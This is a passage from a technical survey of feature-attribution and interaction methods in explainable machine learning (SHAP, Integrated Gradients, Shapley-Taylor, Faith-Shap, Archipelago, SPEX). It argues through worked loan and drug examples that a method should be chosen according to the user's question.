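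Training can make models smoother, and Günther and colleagues cite studies in which people found the gradients of robust image classifiers easier to interpret than those of ordinary ones. So the reply about trained models is strongest where a developer has deliberately limited how fast the output can change, and weaker for deep trees and for ordinary networks whose smoothness nobody has checked.

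*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares trained tree, linear and neural models that make the same predictions and reports large differences in their attributions. In one experiment, with all models trained on the same data split, attributions agreed perfectly within a class of models but often differed between classes. This suggests that matching predictions don't determine attributions, even for ordinary trained models. The differences aren't evidence that the attributions are wrong, because a tree and a linear model can make the same predictions on a dataset and still respond differently to a small change in income.

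*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence of XAI methods. It criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. Bilodeau and colleagues' objection doesn't depend on that view, because it applies when a user has a definite question that the scores can't answer.

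### A question that SHAP can answer

Scientists often discard features whose average absolute SHAP scores are low. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can be a mistake even when a feature's score is zero for every input that could occur in the data. The paper's example is a function on a ring, found by linear programming, but a small table is enough to show the problem.

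Suppose a quarter of a lender's applicants have low incomes and apply at a branch, a quarter have high incomes and apply at a branch, and half have middle incomes and apply online. The model gives these outputs, where an asterisk marks combinations that never occur:

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 50 | 60* | 70 |
| Online | 90* | 60 | 30* |

Suppose SHAP replaces absent features with values from the data, regardless of which features are present. For a low-income applicant at a branch, adding income first raises the average output from 60 to (50 + 90)/2 = 70, a change of +10. Adding the branch first leaves the average at 60, and adding her income then lowers it to 50, a change of −10. SHAP averages the two changes, so her attribution for income is 0. The changes are −10 and +10 for a high-income applicant at a branch, and both are 0 for a middle-income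 one. Income therefore gets an attribution of 0 for all three applicants, even though the model's output at a branch is 20 points lower for low-income applicants than for high-income ones.

The outputs for combinations that never occur hide the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose including such combinations when calculating the average. In the example, a low-income applicant who applied online would get +20 for income, so the average would no longer be zero. The researchers prove that if a feature's SHAP score is zero for every combination of the features' observed values, whether or not those values occur together, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations. The converse also holds.

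To apply this, a developer only has to shuffle each column of the dataset independently before computing the scores. Further theorems show that a feature with a small average score then has little effect on the model's output over the shuffled data. One of these theorems covers KernelSHAP, the usual way of estimating SHAP scores, and holds no matter how accurate the estimates are.

Bilodeau and colleagues rule out this kind of guarantee for local questions. The two results are compatible because Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the scores at many inputs to ask whether a feature matters anywhere in a defined set of inputs. In the applicant's case, someone tries to infer the model's behaviour in one small region from the scores at a single input.

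### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to solve it. They find that this simple approach can outperform more complex attribution methods. Each line in the drawing needs only two evaluations. At incomes 1.5 and 2.5, the first model outputs 56 and 60, and the second outputs 60 and 56.

Harder questions require more evaluations. Suppose the applicant wants to know the output to within 1 point at every income from 1.5 to 2.5, and the output never changes by more than 20 points per unit of income. Ten evenly spaced evaluations are enough, because every income in the range is within 0.05 of one she has tested. A grid with ten values for each of ten features would need ten billion evaluations.

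If someone only wants to know what share of nearby changes would raise their credit score, random sampling takes much less computation. With 1,000 random changes, they can estimate the share to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many features there are. But they could miss harmful changes that are very rare among the nearby ones.

The lender can easily run these tests, but an applicant who receives only a list of scores can't, because she has no access to the model. If she wants to know what a small raise would do, the lender could compute the answer and send her that instead of the scores.

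## Choosing an interaction method by what one is looking for

An interaction method with a size limit k must assign the synergies of larger groups to groups within that limit, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest choosing how to do this based on the user's goal. They think top-distributing methods such as Shapley-Taylor may be preferable for finding strong interactions of size k. Iterative methods such as Recursive Shapley, which also give part of a larger synergy to groups smaller than k, may be preferable for an explanation that should emphasise all interactions up to size k. This advice is their opinion, and they report no experiment that tests it.

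### A pair that disappears

Tsai and colleagues name interactions between medicines as something people would want to measure. Suppose a model predicts how many points a patient's symptoms improve, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 if the patient takes drugs A, B and C:

x₁x₂ − 3x₁x₂x₃.

A and B together bring an improvement of one point. No other pair has any effect, and no drug works alone. A patient who takes all three gets two points worse. With baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1), the model has two synergies, 1 for A and B and −3 for all three drugs. With k = 2, a complete method has to share out the −3 among the single drugs and the pairs:

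| Score | A and B | A and C | B and C | Each single drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own synergy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Augmented Recursive Shapley | 1/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/2 | −3/2 | −3/2 | 1/2 |

Someone who follows the advice and uses Shapley-Taylor to search for strong pairs would miss A and B, the only pair that has an effect by itself, and would find the other two pairs instead. Augmented Recursive Shapley at least gives A and B the correct sign, but it also ranks the other two pairs higher. Faith-Shap gives A and B the wrong sign.

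The scores are calculated correctly. A and B have a joint effect of +1 without C and −2 with C. As in the majority vote, Shapley-Taylor gives the first case twice the weight of the second, so the two effects cancel, while Faith-Shap weights them equally. Each method can give interacting features a score of 0, but for different functions. Faith-Shap would give A and B a score of 0 if the coefficient were −2 instead of −3, and augmented Recursive Shapley would if it were −4.5.

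So "strong interaction" needs a more precise definition before it can guide the choice of a method. A doctor who asks whether A and B help each other wants the pair's own synergy, which takes four evaluations of the model. The output with both features, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither, is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Checking every pair among n features takes only 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 evaluations, because the pairs share the evaluations with one feature or none. Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 model outputs to estimate Faith-Shap's pair scores on 15-word film reviews. Computing every pair's synergy on those reviews would take 121, with no sampling error.

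A complete explanation can also contain these exact pair scores if the method assigns every larger synergy to single features. Each drug then gets −1, the pair of A and B gets 1, and the total is −2, as required. Such a method satisfies the four basic axioms and the baseline test for interactions. It is the opposite of a top-distributing method, so the advice to use a top-distributing method is wrong for this kind of search.

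The advice makes more sense for someone looking for pairs that matter within larger groups. For example, a model with 20 features might compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ and ignore the other 16. No pair has a synergy of its own, so a direct search of all 190 pairs finds nothing. Shapley-Taylor gives positive scores to the six pairs within the group of four and 0 to the other 184. Augmented Recursive Shapley and Faith-Shap do the same, though neither is top-distributing. So being top-distributing isn't the most important property for someone who only wants the relevant pairs to stand out.

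### Showing everything up to the limit

The further a synergy's size exceeds the limit k, the less an iterative method emphasises all interactions up to size k and the more it behaves like a top-distributing method. With k = 3, Recursive Shapley gives 6% of a four-way synergy to single features, 56% to pairs and 38% to groups of three. For a ten-way synergy, the figures are 1%, 27% and 72%.

The shares don't reveal interactions among small groups of features in either case. No pair has any effect by itself in x₁x₂x₃x₄, and the 56% only reflects how the method distributes points that belong to all four features together. A reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the features interact in pairs.

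A plainer explanation would give each group up to size k its own synergy, followed by a single remainder for everything larger. The doctor would read that A and B together are worth 1 point and that larger combinations are worth −3. This requires one extra evaluation, at the full input, and the numbers still add up to −2. A large remainder also warns the reader that k is too small, which none of the complete methods does. (A remainder near zero is less reassuring, since large synergies of opposite sign may cancel within it.)

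### Cancellation in published examples

In one example from Tsai and colleagues, every Shapley-Taylor score is 0. It uses the same 11-person task, but each pair loses 0.2 units instead of 0.1, so the whole team's payoff is 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor still gives each person 0, so by completeness and symmetry every pair also gets 0. Yet a team of five produces 3 units. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which predicts about 2.8 units for that team.

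Cancellation affects attributions as well. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, consider the model

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

where each feature goes from 0 to 1. By itself x₈ adds 7 and x₄ adds 4, but their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. The reason is that x₅, x₆ and x₇ can nearly replace x₈, so it has strongly negative joint effects with them. Chang and colleagues blame completeness, which they say undervalues features whose roles overlap. Their alternative starts from the effect a feature has alone and adds only its positive joint effects with other features. This gives x₈ a score of 7 and x₄ a score of 4.

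For the three drugs, the same rule gives A and B 1/3 each and C 0, whereas the Shapley values are −1/2, −1/2 and −1. Drug C turns an improvement into a deterioration, but the rule leaves it out because it can never raise the output. This omission is acceptable when looking for features that could help, but dangerous when looking for harm. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding negative interactions can misrepresent a feature where a fall in the output is meaningful, and they say the application should determine how to treat such interactions.

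### Predicting the output with features missing

A third use of interaction scores is to predict what the model would output if some features were removed, by adding up the scores of the groups that remain. For the approval model x₁x₂x₃, the correct output is 0 for each of the six applicants who supply only one or two of the three documents. With k = 2, the methods predict:

| Method | One document | Two documents | Sum of squared errors |
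|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Shapley | 1/9 | 4/9 | 0.63 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/8 | 1/8 | 0.09 |

Faith-Shap beats the two methods above it because, with three features, its definition amounts to minimising this sum among all scores that match the model at the baseline and the full input. Recursive Shapley does worst because it gives positive scores to both single documents and pairs, and these add up in the prediction for an applicant with two documents.

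Faith-Banzhaf, a second method of Tsai and colleagues, does better still because it doesn't have to match the output exactly for applicants with no documents or all three. It fits all eight inputs with equal weight and also gives the empty group a score, here 1/8. As a result, it predicts 1/8 for an applicant with no documents and 7/8 for one with all three. Its scores don't satisfy completeness, so they can't be used to divide up the actual output.

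The two methods differ more when there are many features. With ten features, Faith-Shap places 39% of its weight on inputs with exactly one feature present or exactly one missing, and 7% on inputs with five present. Equal weighting places 2% on the first group and 25% on the second, because far more subsets have five features than one or nine. A user who expects to lose one feature at a time has reason to prefer Faith-Shap, while one who expects each feature to be missing half the time should prefer equal weighting.

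Other weightings are possible. If nearly all the applicants forget just one document, it makes sense to fit the inputs with two documents and ignore those with a single document. The best complete scores are then −1/3 for each document and 2/3 for each pair, which predict the model's output on those inputs exactly. If only applicants with a single document matter, the best scores are 0 for each document and 1/3 for each pair, the same as Shapley-Taylor's.

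But tailoring the weights in this way can break the null feature axiom. Suppose the model is x₁x₂, there is a third feature it doesn't use, and we want one score per feature. If we fit only the inputs with one feature missing, the unused feature gets a score of −1/3 instead of 0.

### Archipelago: finding a group and scoring it

*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) argues that detecting an interaction and attributing part of the output to it are different tasks, and that methods such as Shapley-Taylor confuse them. Its example is the phrase "bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", on which Janizek and colleagues had tried Integrated Hessians. Shapley-Taylor also gives pairs of these adjectives positive scores, although readers expect negative ones.

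If "bad" and "awful" each lower a rating by 3 points alone but lower it by 4 together, the pair's synergy is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2, while its total effect is −4. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn likewise distinguish marginal interactions, the subject of their paper, from total interactions, which include the interactions of a group's subgroups.

Archipelago, the system that Tsang and colleagues built, uses a different score for each task. To detect interacting pairs, it measures the joint effect of two features in two contexts, with all the other features present and with all of them absent. It squares the two effects, so that opposite signs don't cancel, and averages them. In the drug model, A and B score (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5, and each of the other two pairs scores (0² + 3²)/2 = 4.5. With only two contexts, scoring every pair among 40 features takes 1,642 evaluations. A pair gets a score of 0 if its joint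 effect appears only when some of the other features are present and others are absent, but Tsang and colleagues consider such cases unlikely.

Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into separate groups. It scores each group by its total effect, which is the output with only that group present minus the baseline output. The scores add up to the total change if the groups don't interact. For the three drugs, the result is a single group with a score of −2. The score is correct, but it no longer shows that A and B would help a patient who stopped taking C.

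Tsang and colleagues used four artificial functions of 40 features to test how well each method ranked the interacting pairs above the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. All the Shapley-based methods scored 1 on a function built from products of pairs. On the other three functions, which contain interactions among 20 features at once, Archipelago still scored 1. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.50 to 0.51, and Shapley-Taylor scored 0.55 on two of them and 0.78 on the third.

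These failures come from sampling rather than from the definitions of the two indices. Calculated exactly, both would rank the pairs perfectly, because they give every interacting pair in these functions a non-zero score and every other pair 0. But exact calculation needs 2⁴⁰ evaluations, and a random sample hardly ever includes the contexts in which a 20-way interaction shows up. The functions also suit Archipelago, because their interactions are visible in at least one of its two contexts.

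For attribution, Tsang and colleagues compared scores with the sentiment that people had assigned to words and phrases from film reviews. They used the language model BERT and looked at the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. The correlations were:

| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.737 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.657 | 0.286 |
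| Integrated Hessians | not applicable | 0.128 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.160 | −0.018 |

People had labelled the sentiment of the whole phrase, which corresponds to a total effect, so methods that measure only what a group adds beyond its parts were bound to do badly. Integrated Gradients did far better than these methods even though it has no interaction scores. The table is therefore good evidence for using total effects to show readers the tone of a phrase, but it doesn't show that Shapley-Taylor is bad at measuring interactions. Also, methods that couldn't handle larger groups were scored only on pairs. Agreement with human labels is an imperfect test of an explanation, since a correct explanation of a model that misreads a phrase would disagree with the labels.

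### Searching long texts for a few large interactions

All the methods so far take a lot of computation on long inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmarks of shapiq, a software library for Shapley interactions, use datasets with at most 20 features. With 20 features, one can still evaluate all of the roughly one million subsets. A 1,000-word text has 499,500 pairs of words and about 8 trillion groups of five.

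SPEX can search such a text because it assumes that only a few interactions are large. It looks for the few groups of words, of any size, that account for most of the variation in the output when words are masked, rather than scoring every group up to some size k.

It measures interactions by Fourier coefficients rather than synergies. Each group of features has a function that equals +1 when an even number of its features are present and −1 when an odd number are. Any model's outputs on masked inputs are a weighted sum of these functions, and the weights are the Fourier coefficients. Multiplying the coefficient of a group S by (−2)^|S| gives the group's Banzhaf interaction index.

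Kang and colleagues chose this measure because it is less sensitive to noise. Calculating the synergy of five features involves adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so if each output has an independent error of typical size 1, the synergy has an error of about 5.7. An earlier algorithm that searched for synergies directly failed in practice because of this sensitivity to noise. A Fourier coefficient is an average over outputs, so errors shrink instead.

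The search works in three steps:

- SPEX evaluates the model on masks arranged so that the outputs yield sums of coefficients, each covering many groups. If few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain at most one of them.
- It repeats the evaluations with a chosen set of features switched from present to masked or the reverse. A group's coefficient changes sign if the group shares an odd number of features with that set. The pattern of signs over many such sets identifies the group, and an error-correcting code from telecommunications makes this work despite interference from small coefficients.
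- It subtracts the interactions it has found from the sums and looks again for others.

With the settings in the paper, a text of 1,000 words needs about 40,000 model outputs.

One can convert SPEX's result into other scores afterwards. In the drug model, the coefficient of the pair A and B is −1/8 and that of all three drugs is 3/8. Multiplying their sum by 4 gives 1, the pair's own synergy, although the pair's Banzhaf index is −1/2. The conversion works because SPEX keeps the three-way coefficient instead of dividing it among pairs. If a model has only a few large interactions, one can report them all at their actual size and need not choose between top-distributing and iterative methods.

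Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on 160 film reviews and with a small Llama model on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. They measured how much of the variation in the model's output each method could predict over 10,000 random masks per example. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score single features. On short inputs, Faith-Banzhaf with a high limit on interaction size came close to SPEX, but its running time grew rapidly with input length.

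This test weights all masks equally, as Faith-Banzhaf does. A random mask of a 1,000-word text nearly always removes between 450 and 550 words, so the figure is almost useless for predicting what happens when a reader deletes a sentence. In a second, more relevant test, Kang and colleagues removed the few features that each method ranked as most influential and measured the change in output. For inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX did best on both question-answering datasets, and on the film reviews it did about as well as the methods that score pairs. On longer inputs it beat the single-feature methods.

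HotpotQA also marks the sentences that a person needs to answer each question, never more than three. SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched these sentences better than the ten strongest from Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf with k = 3, at every number of masks tested. In one case with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three marked sentences.

Another case shows that single-word scores can miss interactions between words. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrong 92% of the time. SHAP scored the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version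 of the puzzle.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needs fewer evaluations because it also uses the fact that, in language models, large groups of features that interact often contain smaller groups that interact. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. The features it selects influence the output over 20% more than those chosen by single-feature methods. Butler also applies it to attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between words. By accounting for interactions, Butler could remove more heads than single-head scores allowed.

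Both assumptions depend on how one measures an interaction. The approval model x₁x₂x₃ has a single synergy and no smaller interactions, but it has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each group of features, including the empty group. A product of 20 features still has one synergy, but it has more than a million Fourier coefficients, all equally tiny. A random mask keeps all 20 features about once in a million times, so SPEX would almost certainly treat the model as a constant. Archipelago would find every pair in the product, because one of its two contexts keeps all the other features. A user who needs to know what the model's output on the complete input depended on should therefore check that context separately, even if SPEX predicts the outputs on random masks almost perfectly.

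## Choosing an attribution method by the question asked

Data scientists often get conflicting attributions and have little guidance on which to trust. To study this problem, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the scores would differ, since the methods use different scales. They considered methods to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

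The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On the defendants, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input. But both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Yet it was 0.90 between KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered inputs. (These two scored patches of the image instead of single pixels.)

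In a second study, 25 academics and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations. They preferred KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. Their common reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer, that its answer matched their intuition, or that people normally use LIME and SHAP for tables. None of these concerns what the explanation is for. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them and two used some measure of faithfulness to the model. (The paper's headline figure of 86% refers to the first twelve of these people.)

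Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is not a contradiction, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. They would first check that both methods explain the same output, with the same features, baseline and treatment of absent features, and that sampling error is small. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that the methods agree. But a Shapley value that ranks the features in the same order as a gradient still doesn't give users the slope if that is what they need.

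### Explanations as local approximations

A paper from some of the same researchers explains much of the pattern. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all approximate the model F near the input x by a simpler model g. Each method makes random changes ξ to the input, which define its neighbourhood, and has a loss ℓ that measures how badly g imitates F there. The explanation is the g that minimises

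E[ ℓ(F, g, x, ξ) ],

where E is the average over the random changes. In all eight methods g is linear, and its weights are the attributions. Some methods use a squared-error loss, which compares the outputs of F and g, and others use a gradient-matching loss, which compares their slopes.

Applied to the original loan model, with the applicant at (2, 3) and the baseline at (0, 0), seven of the methods give these scores:

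| Method | Inputs it considers | What it matches | Income | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny changes in any direction | Slopes | 16 | 7 |
| SmoothGrad | Normally distributed changes (here with standard deviation 1) | Slopes | 16 | 8 |
| Gradient × input | The end of the line from baseline to input | Slopes | 32 | 21 |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole of that line | Slopes | 16 | 13 |
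| LIME | Features switched to baseline, with more weight on inputs close to the original | Outputs | 14 to 20 | 15 to 21 |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched to baseline, with Shapley's weights | Outputs | 14 | 15 |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time switched to baseline | Outputs | 20 | 21 |

LIME's scores depend on how quickly its weights fall with distance from the original input. The ranges are for a version of LIME whose linear model includes a constant. The eighth method, C-LIME, fits the model's outputs over the same input changes that SmoothGrad uses, and it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad on average.

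The gradient and SmoothGrad measure points per unit of a feature, while the other methods in the table measure points for the feature's whole change from its baseline. Han and colleagues found that the methods fell into the same two groups on a network that predicts life expectancy, so some of what practitioners saw as disagreement comes from a difference in units.

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that an explanation accurate in one neighbourhood of an input can be inaccurate in another. Let d be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any explanation g of the permitted kind can achieve. Then however accurate g is in one neighbourhood of an input x, there is another neighbourhood of x where its largest error is at least d. The proof uses the input where g does worst. By the definition of d, the error there is at least d, so the line from x to that input can serve as the second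 neighbourhood.

Suppose we keep the applicant's credit history at three years, so that her score is 59 + 4x₁ + 3x₁², and approximate it by a straight line for incomes from 0 to 2. The tangent at her income has the correct slope, 16, but is 12 points too low at income 0. The line 57.5 + 10x₁ has the smallest possible maximum error, 1.5 points, so d = 1.5, but its slope of 10 would understate the effect of a small raise on her score.

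The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It proves that every explanation does badly somewhere, but not that another explanation would do better there. Someone who cared only about the largest error over the range could call the second line the best explanation. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem doesn't imply that any explanation does badly. The two lines are a better argument for choosing a method by the question, because each line correctly answers a different question.

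Han and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing, which they call model recovery. If the model is simple enough to serve as g, the method should be able to return it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion pass it for binary features. None of the eight methods passes for features with several discrete values, because switching between the actual and baseline values can miss everything in between. Among the methods that pass, the user should choose the one whose neighbourhood suits the purpose.

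Model recovery is a suitable rule for people who want to predict the effect of a change, but the wrong one for people who want to divide up a score. For 4x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 3), the gradient recovers the weights 4 and 3, while Integrated Gradients gives 8 and 9 and so fails the rule. But completeness, linearity and null feature together require 8 and 9, so every method that satisfies those axioms fails model recovery on continuous features. Han and colleagues suggest repairing Integrated Gradients by not multiplying by the input. For the loan model, this leaves average slopes of 8 and 4.33, which no longer add up to the 29 points.

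Benchmarks have the same bias. Han and colleagues altered the features each method ranked lowest and scored the method by how little the life-expectancy network's output changed. When they replaced the features with zeros, the methods that measure change from a baseline did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A developer who picks a method from a published ranking is therefore also choosing the question the ranking was based on.

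### What "absent" should mean

A user of Shapley values must also decide what the model outputs when a feature is absent. For example, a lender might score applicants with the model 50 + 10x₁, where x₁ is income. The lender also records x₂, the value of the applicant's home, but the model does not use it. Both features are measured in standard deviations above the average and are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 scores 60.

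The lender could compare her with a fixed baseline, such as someone at (−1, −1), or use marginal averaging, or use conditional averaging over people who match her. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls marginal averaging the interventional approach and conditional averaging the observational approach. Someone whose home is one standard deviation above average has an expected income of 0.8, and so an expected score of 58.

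| Absent values come from | Neither present | Income only | Home only | Both | Income's score | Home's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (−1, −1) | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| The data, independently | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Matching people in the data | 50 | 60 | 58 | 60 | 6 | 4 |

The first two rows support the usual null feature axiom, under which a feature should get no credit if changing it never changes the output. The last row supports a different judgement, that a feature should get no credit only if knowing it never changes the output we expect. Chen and colleagues point out that the conditional scores still satisfy Shapley's own axioms, because the home changes the payoff in the conditional game.

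Kumar and colleagues call this the indirect influence debate. The first judgement suits an auditor checking for a forbidden column. An auditor looking for redlining, where a seemingly neutral feature stands in for a protected one, may prefer the second. But the home's 4 points don't show that the lender did anything wrong. Any model that uses income would give the home some credit, and here the applicant would have scored 60 whatever her home was worth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking correlations directly can also reveal stand-in features.

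Conditional scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues consider adding an exact copy of a feature. If the lender also recorded the home's value in a second currency, income's score would fall from 6 to 4.67 and the two home columns would get 2.67 each, even though the model and the applicant were the same. Conditional scores are also harder to compute, because in principle each group of present features needs its own conditional distribution. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this as their disadvantage. The interventional approach avoids this difficulty but uses unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" and take it as a reason for caution about Shapley values in general.

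Chen and colleagues reply that each approach is right for some purpose, and test this on two datasets. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on Lending Club loans, then set each applicant's features to their averages, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when interventional scores determined the order. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the change that the test measures.

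The second, more informative test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to use only one gene from each correlated group, so its weights miss some of the 40. Conditional scores share credit within each group, and ranking genes by these scores recovered more of the 40. However, training a less sparse model and using interventional scores can share credit in a similar way.

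The fixed baseline matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey report earlier findings that Integrated Gradients can reverse the signs of most features' scores when the baseline changes from zero to an average. They don't count this as a fault unless the researcher hides the baseline or claims that the scores are the only correct ones. That seems right, because whom to compare against is part of the question.

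### Four users of one credit model

Return to the original loan model, and suppose that the lender approves applicants with at least 100 points. Our applicant has 79.

A loan officer who has to account for an applicant's credit score in her file needs completeness, the null feature axiom and a baseline his readers will recognise, such as the minimum-income applicant. He doesn't need the attributions to indicate what she should do next. If he compares her file from year to year, demand monotonicity favours the Shapley value. If the features were sums of money in different accounts, proportionality would favour Integrated Gradients. If neither reason applies, he can report 8 points for income, 9 for history and 12 for the two jointly, and leave the 12 undivided. No attribution method can establish how many of those 12 points are really due to income. He should also report the score from which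 the attributions start. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what data-protection experts want from explanations, used a refusal in which SHAP scores lead from an average of 0.7 for "good credit" down to 0.32. Without the 0.7, readers couldn't tell what the SHAP scores were added to.

An analyst is worried about mistakes in reported income. Using the gradient, she estimates that a 500-dollar error changes this score by about 0.8 points. She needs a method that is accurate for small changes to the input, but she doesn't need completeness or a baseline. If the lender switched to decision trees, the gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so she would have to change the income and rerun the model instead.

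The applicant wants to be approved, so she needs a counterfactual explanation, which is a changed application that the model would approve. About 10,900 dollars more income would be enough, or three more years of credit history. Neither figure appears in any of the attributions. The Shapley values rank history slightly above income but don't show how much more of either she needs. Extrapolating the gradient gives 13,100 dollars, which is too high because the slope rises with income. She doesn't need completeness or continuity, and continuity conflicts with recourse in some models.

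Even then, the smallest change may not be the easiest for her. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 20 people in which the counterfactuals they preferred matched the closest ones in only 63.81% of cases. The paper's own model of how people choose, which accounts for individual preferences, predicted the preferred counterfactuals with 84.37% accuracy.

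An economist wants to know whether a long credit history makes people more likely to repay. She uses the model only to learn about borrowers, so completeness is of little use to her. The usual null feature axiom can even get in the way, since the trained model may have ignored a feature that is as informative as the one it used. She needs an accurate model and scores that change little with retraining. Conditional scores can then suggest what to study, but they can't establish a cause, because people with long histories may also be older or have steadier jobs. Sarpong and Commey warn against inferring from an attribution, without a causal model, that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

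Attributions for images can also mislead. *Feature salience* (2026) found that they depended more on how conspicuous a feature was than on how informative it was for the task. Watermarks tended to get high scores, but inverting the colour encoding led most methods to give them low scores.

### Do matched explanations help people?

A direct test of matching explanations to tasks would give some people an explanation that suits their task and others one that doesn't. None of the recent studies below does quite this, though several show that the task matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that heat maps helped people detect a bias in an image model and learn new strategies from an image model, but didn't help them understand a model's failures. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, and these people may have needed to know what the model detected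 there. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to identify a game-playing agent's goal. With feature attributions they were right 22.5% of the time, and for some goals they consistently made the same wrong guess.

Feature weights also look like a poor guide to what would change a prediction. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) simulates how people reason from explanations. Its two main strategies for answering that question from feature weights were right only about 45% to 50% of the time.

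Counterfactuals aren't always better. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people making loan decisions understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations. This fits the idea of matching the method to the question, since the person assessing an application doesn't have to change it, but the study didn't set out to test that idea. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of predictions about business processes, people who believed the model was accurate did worst with counterfactuals (1.85 out of 4), while those who believed it was inaccurate did best with them (2.84). But these groups had already scored 1.70 and 2.39 before seeing any explanation, so counterfactuals didn't cause most of the difference.

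*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to check beforehand whether an explanation suits its purpose. The method estimates how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation, beyond what the person using it already knows. For one task, judging the sentiment of reviews, most of the explanations could add almost nothing. People in a study of that task didn't benefit from them, as the method would have predicted before the study was run.

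*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence that explanations help users as mixed, and cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right. So the case for choosing a method by purpose still rests mostly on mathematics. The mathematics shows that nobody can work out a required raise from a list of Shapley values, but it doesn't show that people do better when they get the right kind of explanation.

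### Vague goals and interested parties

People often don't have one clear goal. A refused applicant may want to know why she was refused, whether the decision was fair and what to do now. These questions can be answered separately. One letter can contain both an account of the score and a change that would win approval, as long as it labels them. But a long letter is harder to understand, and someone still has to decide which questions to leave out. A developer who is just exploring a model has no definite question yet, so she can reasonably run several methods and treat the results as hypotheses to test on the model.

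More than one method may also suit a clear goal. The loan officer may have no reason to prefer the Shapley value to Integrated Gradients, even though the two methods rank different features as the main reason for the score. He could then say that income and history contributed about equally, which is true of both sets of attributions. If he must name one reason, the choice is a convention, and he should follow it for every applicant.

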